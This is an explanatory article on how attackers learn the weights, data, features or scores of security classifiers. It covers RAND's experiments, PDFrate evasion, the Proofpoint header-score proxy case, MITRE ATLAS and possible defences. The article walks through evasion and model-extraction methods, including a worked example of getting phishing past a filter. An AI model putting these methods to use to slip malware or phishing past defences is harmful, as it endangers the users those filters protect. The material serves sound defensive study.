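# How attackers can obtain the model or training data of a security AI system

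## What an attacker can learn about a defensive model, and by which routes

A security AI system, or defensive model, is software that has learned from examples to detect or block hostile acts. For example, the malware detector on an office laptop scores each program before allowing it to run. A mail filter scores incoming messages for signs of spam or phishing (mail that tricks people into handing over passwords or money). Airport baggage scanner software marks shapes in X-ray images that resemble a knife or a gun. *Ten AI Stepping Stones for Cybersecurity* (Morla, 2019) lists fourteen tasks in computer security alone to which researchers have applied learned models, including detecting intruders in network traffic and stolen data on its way out.

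Antivirus makers used to rely on signatures, which are byte sequences found only in one known piece of malware. That worked until attackers had tools that produce the same malware with different bytes each time. A learned model can catch variants that no signature covers. But its rule for telling malware from harmless software is a file of numbers derived from a collection of examples, and attackers can obtain both the file and the examples.

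When someone downloads a program, the malware detector first turns it into a list of measured properties, called features, such as the file's size, the system functions it calls and the text strings it contains. The model combines the features into a single score using its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. If the score reaches the maker's threshold, the product blocks the program. Otherwise, the program runs and the user notices nothing. A lower threshold catches more malware but also blocks more harmless software. The baggage scanner works the same way, except that its features are the pixels of the image, and a deep neural network (a model with many stacked layers) learns during training which combinations of pixels matter.

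An attacker wants evasion: to change the hostile input so that it scores below the threshold and still does its harm.

### The four things an attacker may know

The usual description of an attacker's knowledge comes from *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on learned models. The survey divides this knowledge into four parts, written (D, X, f, w). D is the training data, including its labels, and X is the set of features. The learning algorithm f covers the kind of model, including its architecture, and the objective that training minimises. The weights are w.

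In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's features, what kind of model it is, its training data and its weights. In a partial-knowledge attack, which Biggio and Roli call gray-box, the attacker typically knows the features and perhaps the kind of model, but has neither the data nor the weights. The attacker then collects similar data and trains a proxy model on it to stand in for the target. An attack designed on the proxy is said to transfer if it also works on the target. In a black-box attack the attacker has no inside knowledge of the features, the kind of model, the data or the weights.

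| Attack | Data D | Features X | Algorithm f | Weights w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | known | known |
| Partial-knowledge, kind of model known | similar data | known | known | estimated |
| Partial-knowledge, kind of model unknown | similar data | known | guessed | estimated |
| Black-box | similar data | guessed | guessed | estimated |

The last row understates what any real attacker knows. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking a malware detector knows what it is for, and so knows roughly what sort of files its maker trained it on. The attacker must also have some idea of the features the detector uses, or changes to the malware will do nothing. Their example is a detector that watches what a program does when it runs. Padding the program with code that never executes has no effect on that detector, though it might fool one that only reads the file.

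The table also leaves out some combinations that matter when material leaks. Researchers mostly assume that the attacker knows the features but lacks the data, whereas somebody who copies a folder of labelled images from a contractor has the data and may know little else. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives an earlier version of the scheme with a fifth item, feedback from the deployed model, such as its verdicts on inputs the attacker submits. An attacker with access to the working system can get this feedback without a leak.

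### A mail filter with three features

Researchers first worked this out with spam filters. Biggio and Roli date the earliest studies to 2004. The filters in those studies were linear, meaning they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. A spammer who knew the weights would change the words with the largest ones first, to alter as little of the message as possible.

An invented filter shows why. It has three features: x₁ is the number of links to newly registered websites, x₂ the number of words about payment, and x₃ is 1 if the recipient has written to the sender before and 0 if not. The score is

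s = 3x₁ + 1x₂ − 2x₃

and the filter blocks any message that scores 5 or more. A phishing message from a stranger, with two such links and three payment words, scores 6 + 3 − 0 = 9.

An attacker who knows the weights can work out how to change the message before sending it. Removing one of the two links lowers the score to 6 and still leaves the victim a link to click. Deleting two payment words lowers it to 4, and the message gets through on the first attempt. The attacker can also see that hijacking the account of someone the recipient knows would be wasted effort here, since it takes a lot of work and lowers the score only as much as deleting two words.

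Now suppose the attacker has only the training data. The attacker can read the messages and their labels to guess which features the filter uses, then train a proxy with a standard algorithm. If the guess is right, the proxy might have weights of 2.6, 0.9 and −1.7 and a threshold of 4.8, which are close to the real filter's values but not identical.

| Version of the message | Real score (blocks at 5) | Proxy score (blocks at 4.8) |
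|---|---|---|
| Original: two links, three payment words | 9 | 7.9 |
| Two links, no payment words | 6 | 5.2 |
| One link, two payment words | 5 | 4.4 |
| One link, one payment word | 4 | 3.5 |

The proxy's weights are in the right order, so the attacker knows to start with the links. However, the proxy passes the third version, which the real filter blocks. A careful attacker allows for such errors by aiming for a score well below the threshold. Biggio and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who seeks the lowest score within reach, partly because a defender can move the threshold slightly to block anything that only just passes.

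An attacker who has neither the weights nor the data can train a rougher proxy on public collections of spam, or open a mailbox behind the same filter and send test messages to it. An attacker who starts by deleting payment words one at a time will have three messages blocked, with scores of 8, 7 and 6, before trying to delete a link. The fourth message scores 3 and gets through, but it no longer mentions payment, which was its purpose. Each failed test also gives the defender a chance to notice the sender.

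Because a neural network has no single weight per feature, an attacker who has the model's weights computes the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each feature would change the score. The attacker moves the input in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and repeats. The goal is to find the altered input x′ with the lowest score g(x′) within a distance d_max of the original x.

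Some researchers hoped that this extra complexity would itself protect a model. Biggio and Roli recount that Šrndić and Laskov built a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in 2013 and found that their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the files. But that attack was suited to linear models. After Biggio, Roli and their co-workers used gradients to evade nonlinear models, Šrndić and Laskov applied the method to PDF detectors and found those vulnerable too. The same line of work showed that an attacker without the target's weights could train a proxy on substitute data, and that attacks developed against the proxy would very likely work on the target. In a 2022 experiment, RAND, an American research institute, tried to measure how much each stolen item helps an attacker in practice.

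### Which secrets a defender can rely on

Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design, so only the key needs to be secret. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) apply this principle to learned models, saying that a defender should assume the attacker knows which algorithm is running and how it works. They expect the training data and the finished model to be harder to get.

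An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything too different. In the simple version that Kloft and Laskov analyse, training computes the average c of all the examples, and the detector raises an alarm when a new input x lies further from c than a set radius r, ‖x − c‖ > r. An attacker who can watch the same traffic can compute nearly the same average without stealing anything, so they assume for their analysis that the attacker knows the model exactly.

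For most defensive models, though, the owner can keep w and D private, and may want to treat them as the key. Biggio and colleagues allow such secrets if they are "well-justified", meaning that the defender has good reason to think they will stay secret.

A leaked model is harder to replace than a leaked cryptographic key. A key is a random number, so its owner can replace it in moments, and the old key is no help in working out the new one. Replacing a model's weights means training again, which requires data. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) notes that most organisations find such data difficult and expensive to collect and label. Retraining on the same data is cheaper but probably gives little protection, because the new model will behave much like the old one. If attacks transfer from a proxy to its target, many should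 also transfer from the old model to its successor. Mail filters are better placed than most systems, since their owners retrain them on fresh spam anyway. A leaked set of X-ray images stays useful to an attacker for longer, because knives do not change much.

### How the knowledge gets out

In reconnaissance, the attacker reads the owner's research papers, technical blogs and product pages, or observes the system from outside, without breaking into anything. This tends to reveal the architecture and features more than the weights. In an accidental exposure, the owner leaves a code server or storage folder open to the internet, and anyone who finds it can copy the contents. In analysis of a shipped product, the attacker takes apart a legitimate copy to get at the model inside. Researchers did this before they bypassed the antivirus model that the firm Cylance shipped to every customer.

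Contractors who label data or maintain equipment often hold copies of the owner's material, and can misuse or lose it. An intruder can break into the owner's network and take files directly. An attacker can also compromise a supplier whose software or service already has access to the owner's systems. Smith and Ingram describe an example from late 2022, when someone published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models. Machines that installed the malicious package sent out user names, system settings and files from the user's home directory.

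Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argue that ordinary hacking of this sort is often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the research literature, provided the attacker already has cyber access. That is a demanding condition, but their argument is still useful because research papers usually assume what the attacker knows without explaining how the attacker learned it.

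MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and the main public record of these methods. MITRE (2023) modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions, and draws on both real attacks and demonstrations by red teams, testers who play the attacker. In one early case, an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system caused losses of over $77 million. The July 2026 edition of *ATLAS* (MITRE, 2026) sorts techniques under 16 tactics, or aims, from reconnaissance to impact. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies from one collaboration with industry, and MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly. Each technique has a maturity label.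 The lowest is Feasible, defined in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) as shown to work in a research or academic setting, followed by Demonstrated and Realized. In the 2026 edition, evading an AI model and collecting AI files from public sources are both Realized, while building a proxy model is only Demonstrated. That suggests MITRE knows of researchers and testers who have built proxies to attack a target, but of no criminal or hostile state that has. A catalogue of reported cases would miss an attacker who did so undetected.

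MITRE ATLAS also lists *Extract AI Model*, a technique that is easy to confuse with theft of the stored model or data. The attacker sends the model many inputs, records its answers, and uses them as labels to train a copy. This requires only the access that a customer has, and it produces a model that behaves like the original without giving the attacker the original's weights or training data. An owner can defend against extraction by limiting the number of queries or withholding scores, but neither measure helps if the weights are on an open server. An attacker may well combine extraction with theft, for instance by training a proxy on leaked data and then using a small number of queries to correct it where it disagrees with the target.

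## RAND's 2022 experiment on what each stolen item is worth

Armed forces want AI systems that can search aerial images for enemy vehicles faster than people can. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) asked how easily an enemy could hide a vehicle from such a system. They first measured how much each piece of inside knowledge would help the enemy.

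The RAND team trained a small convolutional neural network, which detects patterns among neighbouring pixels. They used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten equally common everyday categories, such as dogs, ships and trucks. The network classified 73% of unaltered images correctly. Others have built much more accurate classifiers for CIFAR-10, but the team chose a design that trains quickly because they had to train many models.

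The team attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step instead of many. The attacker shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases the model's error.

Attackers without the weights had to work on a proxy. Where the attacker did not know the architecture, the team assumed a wrong guess, giving the proxy 32 hidden layers where the target had 64. (A note in the same report calls the target a three-layer network, so these numbers may describe the width of the layers.)

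| What the attacker has | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

Keeping everything secret therefore left the defender with 18% accuracy instead of 8%. That is a small gain, since random guessing among ten categories would score 10%. An attacker with no inside knowledge did about 85% as much damage as one who had the weights. Zhang and colleagues consider either result bad enough to disrupt a military operation.

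RAND's researchers suspected that their test made the black-box attack unrealistically easy. CIFAR-10 images are very alike, so a proxy trained on some of them may closely resemble a target trained on others. To imitate an attacker with poorer data, they heavily blurred the proxy's training images and repeated the attack. It was only 2 points less effective, leaving the target at 20% accuracy. But the blurred images still covered the same ten categories as the target's training data. Someone attacking a baggage scanner may not find public images that similar to the scanner's training data, and in that case secrecy is probably worth more than 10 points.

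### Whether the figures support RAND's advice

Zhang and colleagues advise the defender to protect the weights and the training data first, but their figures only weakly support that order. Compared with knowing nothing, an attacker gained 2 points from having the training data and 3 from knowing the architecture. An attacker who already had the data gained 6 more points from the architecture, and one who already knew the architecture gained 5 more from the data. An attacker who had both gained only 2 more from the weights.

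These gaps are small, and the team reports a single figure for each level of knowledge. Training starts from random numbers, so another run might well rank data above architecture. The more reliable result is that data and architecture together were worth 8 points, more than the sum of their separate effects.

The advice makes more sense as a way to make attacks take more work. Without the training data, the attacker has to collect and label a substitute, which the report rates as the most demanding case. An attacker who has the data still has to train a proxy, while one who has the weights can start designing attacks at once. The architecture is also harder to keep secret, because anyone who knows that a system recognises images can be fairly sure it uses a convolutional network, though not of its exact design. In a note, Zhang and colleagues call the advantage from revealed details minor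 and tell defenders to weigh it against the drawbacks of secrecy. They also recommend that the US Department of Defense assess how leaks would affect attacks on its own models, since an experiment on a CIFAR-10 classifier cannot show this.

### Spare models and scrambled inputs

The team tried keeping spare models as a defence against the theft of weights. The owner splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and puts one into service. If the owner has good reason to think that someone has stolen that model's weights, they replace it with a spare. The thief then has the weights of a model that is no longer in use, and attacks developed on it may not transfer to the spare.

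However, each model learns from less data. With CIFAR-10 split three ways, the models fell to 10–12% accuracy under the black-box attack, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data. An owner without spares would be left with 8% accuracy after a theft. Keeping spares therefore gains 2 to 4 points if a theft happens and the owner notices it, but loses 6 to 8 points against attackers who have stolen nothing. Zhang and colleagues would consider keeping spares only where a white-box attack is very likely.

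RAND also tried scrambling the inputs, for instance by shuffling each image's pixels in a way an attacker would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. The shuffling rule works somewhat like a cryptographic key, but an intruder could steal both the rule and the weights if the owner stores them together.

Scrambling lowered the model's accuracy by 20%, because it destroys the local patterns that a convolutional network relies on. The report does not make clear whether accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, from 73% to 53%, or by a fifth, from 73% to about 58%.

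Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a way to judge such a price. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that the defence gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the defended model errs no more often on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the defence pays for itself only when

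p × A > z

If a model is 73% accurate and a defence lowers that by 20 points, the defence is worth using only when attacks make up more than 27% of inputs. Few systems face that many. But in a security system, missing an attack usually does more harm than an ordinary mistake. If it does a hundred times as much, the break-even point falls to about 0.4% of inputs.

### Full knowledge and a Jeep in the desert

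Someone hiding a vehicle from a drone can change only the scene in front of the camera, which is harder than changing every pixel that reaches the model, as the attacker could in the CIFAR-10 experiment. To test this case, the RAND team drove a Jeep around a property in the California desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They put adversarial patches, printed patterns designed to confuse an object detector, on the Jeep and along its route.

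The team designed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors. When they pasted the patches digitally into images, detection rates fell to nearly zero. The printed patches stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

In a technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, members of the same team (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) judged the patches more harshly. They could not find a single frame in which the patches worked as intended. The two accounts seem to use different standards. In the RAND report, a patch has an effect if the detector marks the Jeep as two objects instead of one, whereas in the technical paper the researchers looked for false detections inside the patch and missed objects around it.

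Hartnett and colleagues think the main problem was scale. They designed one patch, 160 pixels wide, on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. At that scale the patch would be 48 metres wide, about 40 times the width of the 4-foot print. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its original size cancelled its effect.

A moving vehicle also has to fool the detector in frame after frame. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even a patch with a 99% success rate would fail about once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second, assuming failures are independent from frame to frame. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real failures would probably come in clusters with longer gaps between them.

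The test does not rule out a better patch. On a small budget, the team spent 1 to 8 hours of graphics-processor time training each detector and tried only one kind of attack. For most patches, they skipped a standard technique for handling changes in angle and size, though the one patch designed to handle changes in size did no better. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) still describes overhead detection as relatively underexplored.

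In the team's audio tests, too, the most effective attacks did not rely on inside knowledge. The team used a system that identified speakers of Mandarin with 82% accuracy. A sophisticated attack, which its inventors designed with full knowledge of a speech-to-text model, lowered that to 70%. Two crude methods required no knowledge of the model, and they lowered accuracy to 56% (adding static) and 32% (reducing the recording's sampling rate). The comparison is somewhat unfair because the team had aimed the sophisticated attack at transcription, not speaker identification.

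### A malware detector in public use

Malware authors have more freedom than someone hiding a Jeep, because they write the file that the detector reads. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) tested attacks on PDFrate, an online service that scores PDF files for malware. PDFrate uses a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each of which classifies a file as malicious or benign. The score is the percentage of trees that classify the file as malicious.

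PDFrate was unusually open because its makers had described 135 of its 202 features and its training set of about 10,000 files was public. Šrndić and Laskov could alter 68 features by adding content that PDFrate counts but PDF readers ignore. To imitate an attacker who lacked the training data, they collected a substitute set of the same size. They started their attacks from 100 malicious files, 97 of which PDFrate had scored at 100%.

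The experiment used two methods. The mimicry attack copied the feature values of a harmless file into the malicious one as far as possible. The gradient attack lowered the score that a proxy gave the malicious file while keeping the file similar to harmless ones. A random forest has no usable gradient, so the proxy for this attack had to be a different kind of model.

| What the attacker knows besides features | Best attack tried | Median PDFrate score afterwards |
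|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Gradient | 33–34% |
| Kind of model | Mimicry | 37% |
| Training data | Gradient | 29% |
| Training data and kind of model | Mimicry | 28% |

As in RAND's experiment, the attacker with the least knowledge achieved most of the reduction in the score. Knowing only the features was enough to lower the median from 100% to about a third, and knowing more lowered it by at most another 6 points. If PDFrate had blocked files scoring 50% or more, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed in every test but one, a mimicry attack by an attacker who knew only the features.

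Unlike RAND, Šrndić and Laskov rank training data second in importance, after the features. For mimicry, learning the kind of model lowered the median from 42% to 37%, and adding the training data lowered it to 28%. Their results support RAND's advice better than RAND's own figures do, because they come from a working malware detector.

The original training data also let the attacker predict whether an attack would work. With the substitute data, the attacker's local copy of PDFrate gave the altered files a median score of 18%, while the real service gave them 37%. With the original data, the local copy gave them 29% and the real service 28%. An attacker with the original data can therefore test files privately and submit only those that will pass, so the defender sees no failed attempts.

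PDFrate's makers had proposed adding examples of expected attacks to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov found that this worked when the defender guessed the attack correctly, but accuracy fell below 10% against a different attack.

Neither study measures the value of keeping features secret. RAND's features were pixels, and Šrndić and Laskov assumed throughout that the attacker knew many of the features. *REPLICANT* (2026) trained an automated attacker on a proxy malware detector, then tested it on a target that used different features. Files already prepared against the proxy got past the target 42.5% of the time. The attacker succeeded 78.8% of the time when it worked on the target directly, using what it had learned from the proxy. Secret features seem to protect best against attackers who cannot interact with the target.

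Other recent work on malware supports the older studies. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that attacks transfer more often between detectors with similar models and similar training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), attackers who knew the parameters of Magika, a model in commercial use, were extremely effective, and keeping a small set of secrets did not stop every attack. However, the weights may give a thief only a limited advantage. According to *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), malware attacks that work better on a known model do not necessarily transfer better, and can even transfer worse. If so, an attack tuned closely to stolen weights might fail once the owner changes the model.

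### What access outsiders have

Researchers often assume that attackers have generous access. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), for example, even the black-box attacker knows what type of features the detector uses and can query it for scores. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) checked such assumptions in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* by surveying 271 people who build or run AI systems about what a third party could access.

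| Item | Open to outsiders | Closed to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Sending inputs to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing the model's outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

The remaining participants gave another answer or none. Only 4.1% reported a system open to white-box evasion, where outsiders have the model and can also send it inputs, while 34.6% reported one open to black-box evasion.

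Participants tended to allow outsiders either few queries or unlimited queries. About 16% allowed fewer than 100, about the same share set no limit, and only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Most of the published black-box attacks whose query counts Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. A limit below 100 would stop those attacks, but not an attacker who tests files on a good proxy and submits only the finished one.

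Some of what owners keep closed is partly public. Nearly half the participants (48.1%) started from another organisation's model and trained it further on their own data. An outsider who identifies the starting model may learn the architecture and, if that model is public, its original weights. Among participants who kept their training data closed, 10% had taken more than three quarters of it from public sources.

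The survey covers AI systems of all kinds, and only 13.7% of the participants' companies worked in cybersecurity. Makers of defensive models may be more careful than average, or may have less choice about exposing them, since an antivirus product has to run on customers' computers. The answers describe only the access that participants knew about. Someone who had left a copy of the model on an open server by mistake would still have answered that outsiders could not reach it.

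## Email scores that let researchers copy Proofpoint's filter (2019)

A model's owner can unintentionally reveal its scores. Proofpoint sells a filter that checks mail before it reaches a customer's mail server. In 2019 the filter recorded several of its scores in the message header, the technical information that travels with a message and is normally hidden by mail programs. Will Pearce and Nick Landers, of the consultancy Silent Break Security, collected these scores and used them to train a copy of the filter.

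Landers and Pearce (2019) presented the work at a security conference on 7 September, in a talk called *42*, and the code went online within two days as *Proof-Pudding* (moohax, 2019). On 30 March 2020 NIST, the US standards agency, published an entry about the weakness, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, in the national database of software vulnerabilities (NIST, 2020). Pearce and Landers refer to "stealing scored datasets" in their notes on the code, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), but the published accounts mention no break-in at Proofpoint or copying of its model's weights. MITRE classes the case as an exercise by researchers.

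### From headers to a proxy

Senders normally don't see what a recipient's filter adds to an email's header. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) identifies bounce messages as the source of the leak. When someone wrote to a nonexistent address, the filter could score the email and pass it to the customer's mail server, which returned it as undeliverable with the scores still in the header. An outsider could therefore learn how the filter scored any message they wrote.

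According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces MITRE's account of the steps, the researchers first had to choose one of several scores in the header. They used simple correlation to find one that tracked the filter's ratings for spam and phishing. This score generally ran from 1 to 999, and a higher number meant a safer message.

They then turned each message into a bag of words, a list of the words it contains that ignores their order, and trained a neural network to predict the score from the list. Because this proxy learned from the filter's own scores rather than from the labels people assigned in a public spam collection, it would tend to copy the filter's mistakes too, which are what an attacker wants to find.

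Because the proxy ran on their own computer, Pearce and Landers could search for the words that raised or lowered its score the most without sending more mail. They then used what they learned to write malicious messages and sent them to the real filter, which scored the messages favourably.

### Why a number teaches more than a verdict

A verdict of "blocked" or "delivered" carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 1 to 999 can carry up to about 10 bits. The score can also change when the verdict does not, so an attacker can measure small improvements to a message that is still far from getting through.

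Suppose the attacker sends four versions of the phishing message to the invented three-feature filter, which blocks at a score of 5, and can see the score each version gets.

| Version of the message | Score | Verdict | What the score teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: two links, three payment words | 9 | Blocked | Starting point |
| One payment word fewer | 8 | Blocked | A payment word adds 1 |
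| One link fewer | 6 | Blocked | A link adds 3 |
| Original, from a known contact | 7 | Blocked | A known contact subtracts 2 |

Four blocked messages have given away all three weights. An attacker who saw only the verdicts would have learned almost nothing from them.

Working out weights by arithmetic is much harder with a large neural network. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues note in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (2021) that algebraic methods can produce a very faithful replica with far fewer queries than it takes to train one. They add that these methods had worked only on networks with few hidden layers before their paper.

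In the conference presentation *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pearce and Severi, 2021), Pearce later ranked model outputs by how useful they are to an attacker. A label alone is good, a label with a score is better, and a score for every possible label is best. Scores show the attacker which way a change to the input moves the model's output.

### How far the copy held

The proxy was crude because it used a bag of words, which leaves out a message's structure. Spambrella, which resells Proofpoint's filter, says on its page *Machine Learning Technology* that the filter may consider more than a million attributes of a message's content and structure, and that a typical message triggers over 300 of them. Findings from the proxy still carried over to the live filter, as in the PDFrate experiments.

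It is unclear how often what worked against the copy also worked against Proofpoint's filter. Neither NIST's entry nor MITRE's summary of the case gives the number of messages collected or the share that got through.

Proofpoint disputes how much the findings mattered. The score the researchers copied was an interim value in a spam engine called MLX, and the product did not use it directly to block anything. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updates in real time and scores mail differently for each recipient. Separate parts of the product looked for viruses and other malware. Proofpoint adds that it updates its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy would soon be out of date.

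Some of Proofpoint's response is persuasive. A better interim score does not guarantee delivery, and scores collected at one address are less useful for predicting those at another if the engine adapts to each recipient. But the researchers chose that interim score because it correlated with the others, so a message that improved it probably improved the rest. The five-minute updates help only if they change which words affect the score, and Proofpoint gives no measurements of that. A rule added to catch a new spam campaign may not change the weights of ordinary business words.

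Proofpoint rated the weakness 3.7 out of 10 (low). The rating includes a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it accounts for the leaked scores but not for any malicious mail that gets through because of them. It also lists the attack code as functional and the report as confirmed, so the company accepted that the attack worked but disputed its importance.

Criminals also write messages to confuse language-based filters, though they may not need a proxy to do it. Egress's *Creating noise* (2024) analyses 40 phishing attacks that hid their harmful content among extra characters, line breaks and legitimate links.

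### What public documents reveal

Sending test messages leaves traces in the target's logs, but an attacker who only reads what the owner and its partners have published leaves far fewer, and often none the owner can see. The table gives a rough estimate of what each kind of document tends to disclose about the training data D, the features X, the algorithm and architecture f, and the weights w.

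| Source | D | X | f | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Origin and size | Often | Usually in detail | Only if the model is public |
| Patents | Rarely | Often | In outline | No |
| Job advertisements | Rarely | Rarely | Toolkits, kinds of model | No |
| Product manuals | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Procurement records | Sometimes | Sometimes | Supplier and product | No |
| Public datasets | In full, if the owner used them | Raw inputs | No | No |

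Research papers reveal the most, because other scientists need the details to repeat the work. The abstract of a paper on CatBERT, a phishing detector that Saxe and others developed at the security firm Sophos, covers three of the four items. The training data came from Sophos's email service, which serves tens of millions of mailboxes, the features came from the emails' text and headers, and the model is a compact transformer, the type of network behind current language models. An attacker would still need the emails and the model's weights.

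Company blogs tend to be less exact, but they describe systems closer to the product in use. Cloudflare, which runs an email security service, explains how it grouped messages to train a model to detect unwanted sales approaches, and says the model looks at sentiment and intent. Proofpoint's *Engineering Insights* lists a September 2022 post on why the company built its own language model instead of using BERT or GPT. A reader can learn from the title alone that at least one of Proofpoint's models did not start from either of these widely available models, and can skip testing attacks on them.

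Pearce and Severi recommend matching patents with research papers, presumably because the same inventors often write both and each document fills gaps in the other. They also point to security product manuals. Procurement records can add information outside the four items, such as the detection rate a buyer demands or the number of false alarms it will accept. An attacker can use these figures to guess how the operator sets the threshold.

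Exercises in MITRE's catalogue suggest how much such knowledge helps an attacker. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used a public paper to build a stand-in for their own detector of malware traffic. It performed about as well as the original, and the researchers then evaded a detector with altered traffic. However, they trained the stand-in on data similar to the company's own, and an outsider would have had to guess what that data looked like. A team at Kaspersky, an antivirus maker, attacked one of its own malware models knowing the features but not the weights, and most of the altered files escaped detection.

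The third exercise concerned GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI at first released only in a smaller version because it feared misuse. Before OpenAI released the full model, researchers at Brown University built their own version from OpenAI's description and public materials. Withholding the weights delayed others by months at most, because the description of D and f was good enough to train new ones.

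### A published threshold

Security firms sometimes publish their models' settings themselves. Empirical Security's *Trojan RAT* describes a model that estimates whether an online code repository contains a genuine demonstration of a software flaw. Criminals set up fake ones to infect anyone who downloads them. The firm adds a repository to its list of exploits only if it scores at least 0.87, and reports that none of 15 fakes scored above 0.64.

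A criminal who wants a fake on that list now knows the threshold and how far earlier attempts fell short of it, but this is of limited use without a way to get scores for new repositories. Knowing the threshold would have been more useful to someone in the position of Pearce and Landers, who could have stopped improving a message as soon as it passed.

The firm considers it worse to include malware by mistake than to miss a real exploit, so its list will miss some real exploits. The same disclosure lets customers see this and decide whether that choice suits them.

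### Defences and what they cost

Proofpoint told customers that they could remove the scores from headers with no loss of protection, though administrators use them to see, in other services, how the filter rated a message. Proofpoint mainly recommended having the filter check that the recipient exists, so that mail to invented addresses never reaches the server that sends the bounce. This keeps the scores available to customers, but anyone with a mailbox behind the filter can still read them, including an attacker who buys the product or takes over an employee's account.

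Rounding the scores makes attacks harder but gives administrators less information. If the invented filter reported only "low", "medium" or "high", with "high" for anything it blocks, all four test messages would come back as "high". Administrators could no longer tell a message that only just crossed the threshold from obvious spam, which they need to do when deciding whether to move the threshold. *PrivacyRaven Has Left the Nest* (2020), the security firm Trail of Bits' introduction to its tool for attacking models, recommends giving users less information because confidence scores and explanations make attacks substantially more effective. But Pearce and Severi list an evasion method that works with labels alone. Rounding raises the number of queries an attacker needs, so it works best together with a limit on queries.

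Attackers can get around such a limit by opening more accounts. In a 2026 entry, MITRE records Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on answers from Claude, Anthropic's language model. That averages fewer than 700 queries per account. A defender who counts each account's queries separately could miss a campaign like this, though few people attacking a mail filter could organise one.

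An owner can also hide the filter's verdict by discarding blocked mail without telling the sender. A phisher then cannot easily tell whether a test message was blocked. But a supplier whose invoice was blocked by mistake cannot easily tell either, so nobody will report the error.

HiddenLayer's *The Machine Learning Adversary Lifecycle* advises owners to keep information about their models confidential. HiddenLayer sells protection for models, so it benefits when owners take the danger seriously, but reviewing a paper about a model before release takes little effort. A reviewer could cut the exact threshold, the full feature list and sample scores, and leave the general method. Cutting more makes it harder for outside researchers to find faults, and researchers may prefer an employer that lets them publish.

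### Secrecy against public scrutiny

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* describes a tension between keeping a model confidential and letting the public use it. Letting the public scrutinize a model creates a similar tension. A buyer comparing two filters needs to know how much hostile mail each one misses and how much legitimate mail it blocks, and an auditor needs to check those figures without relying on the vendor. If a scanner's alarm leads to a search or an arrest, a court may need to know how often the scanner is wrong.

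MITRE's public tests of commercial security products cover much more than the products' learned models. According to Microsoft, one of the companies tested in 2019, MITRE imitated the methods of a state-backed hacking group, released the results, and then published its attack scripts, tools and code. Attackers can study where each product failed, but so can its maker, who can fix the fault, and customers, who can ask whether the maker has fixed it. Sophos' *Game of clones* (2025) notes that several vendors sign up each year. They have commercial reasons to take part, but they evidently do not expect the publicity to ruin their products.

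A vendor can also let others measure performance without revealing its own data. Proofpoint's *Introducing emailbench* presents a public test of how well language models understand email, which the company built entirely from open sources. A developer can train a model to do well on any public test, so an auditor would still want to use some unpublished examples.

Keeping the design secret is hard to justify if it prevents this scrutiny, because RAND's experiment and the attacks on PDFrate suggest that hiding the architecture protects little. Overall detection and false-alarm rates help an attacker even less, because, unlike scores for individual inputs, they do not show which change to an input would lower its score. An owner could therefore publish the overall rates and the general design, and give the individual scores only to auditors who agree to keep them confidential. The public would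 then have to trust the auditors, which is a real drawback if the vendor chooses and pays them.

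## Clearview AI's open code server (2020)

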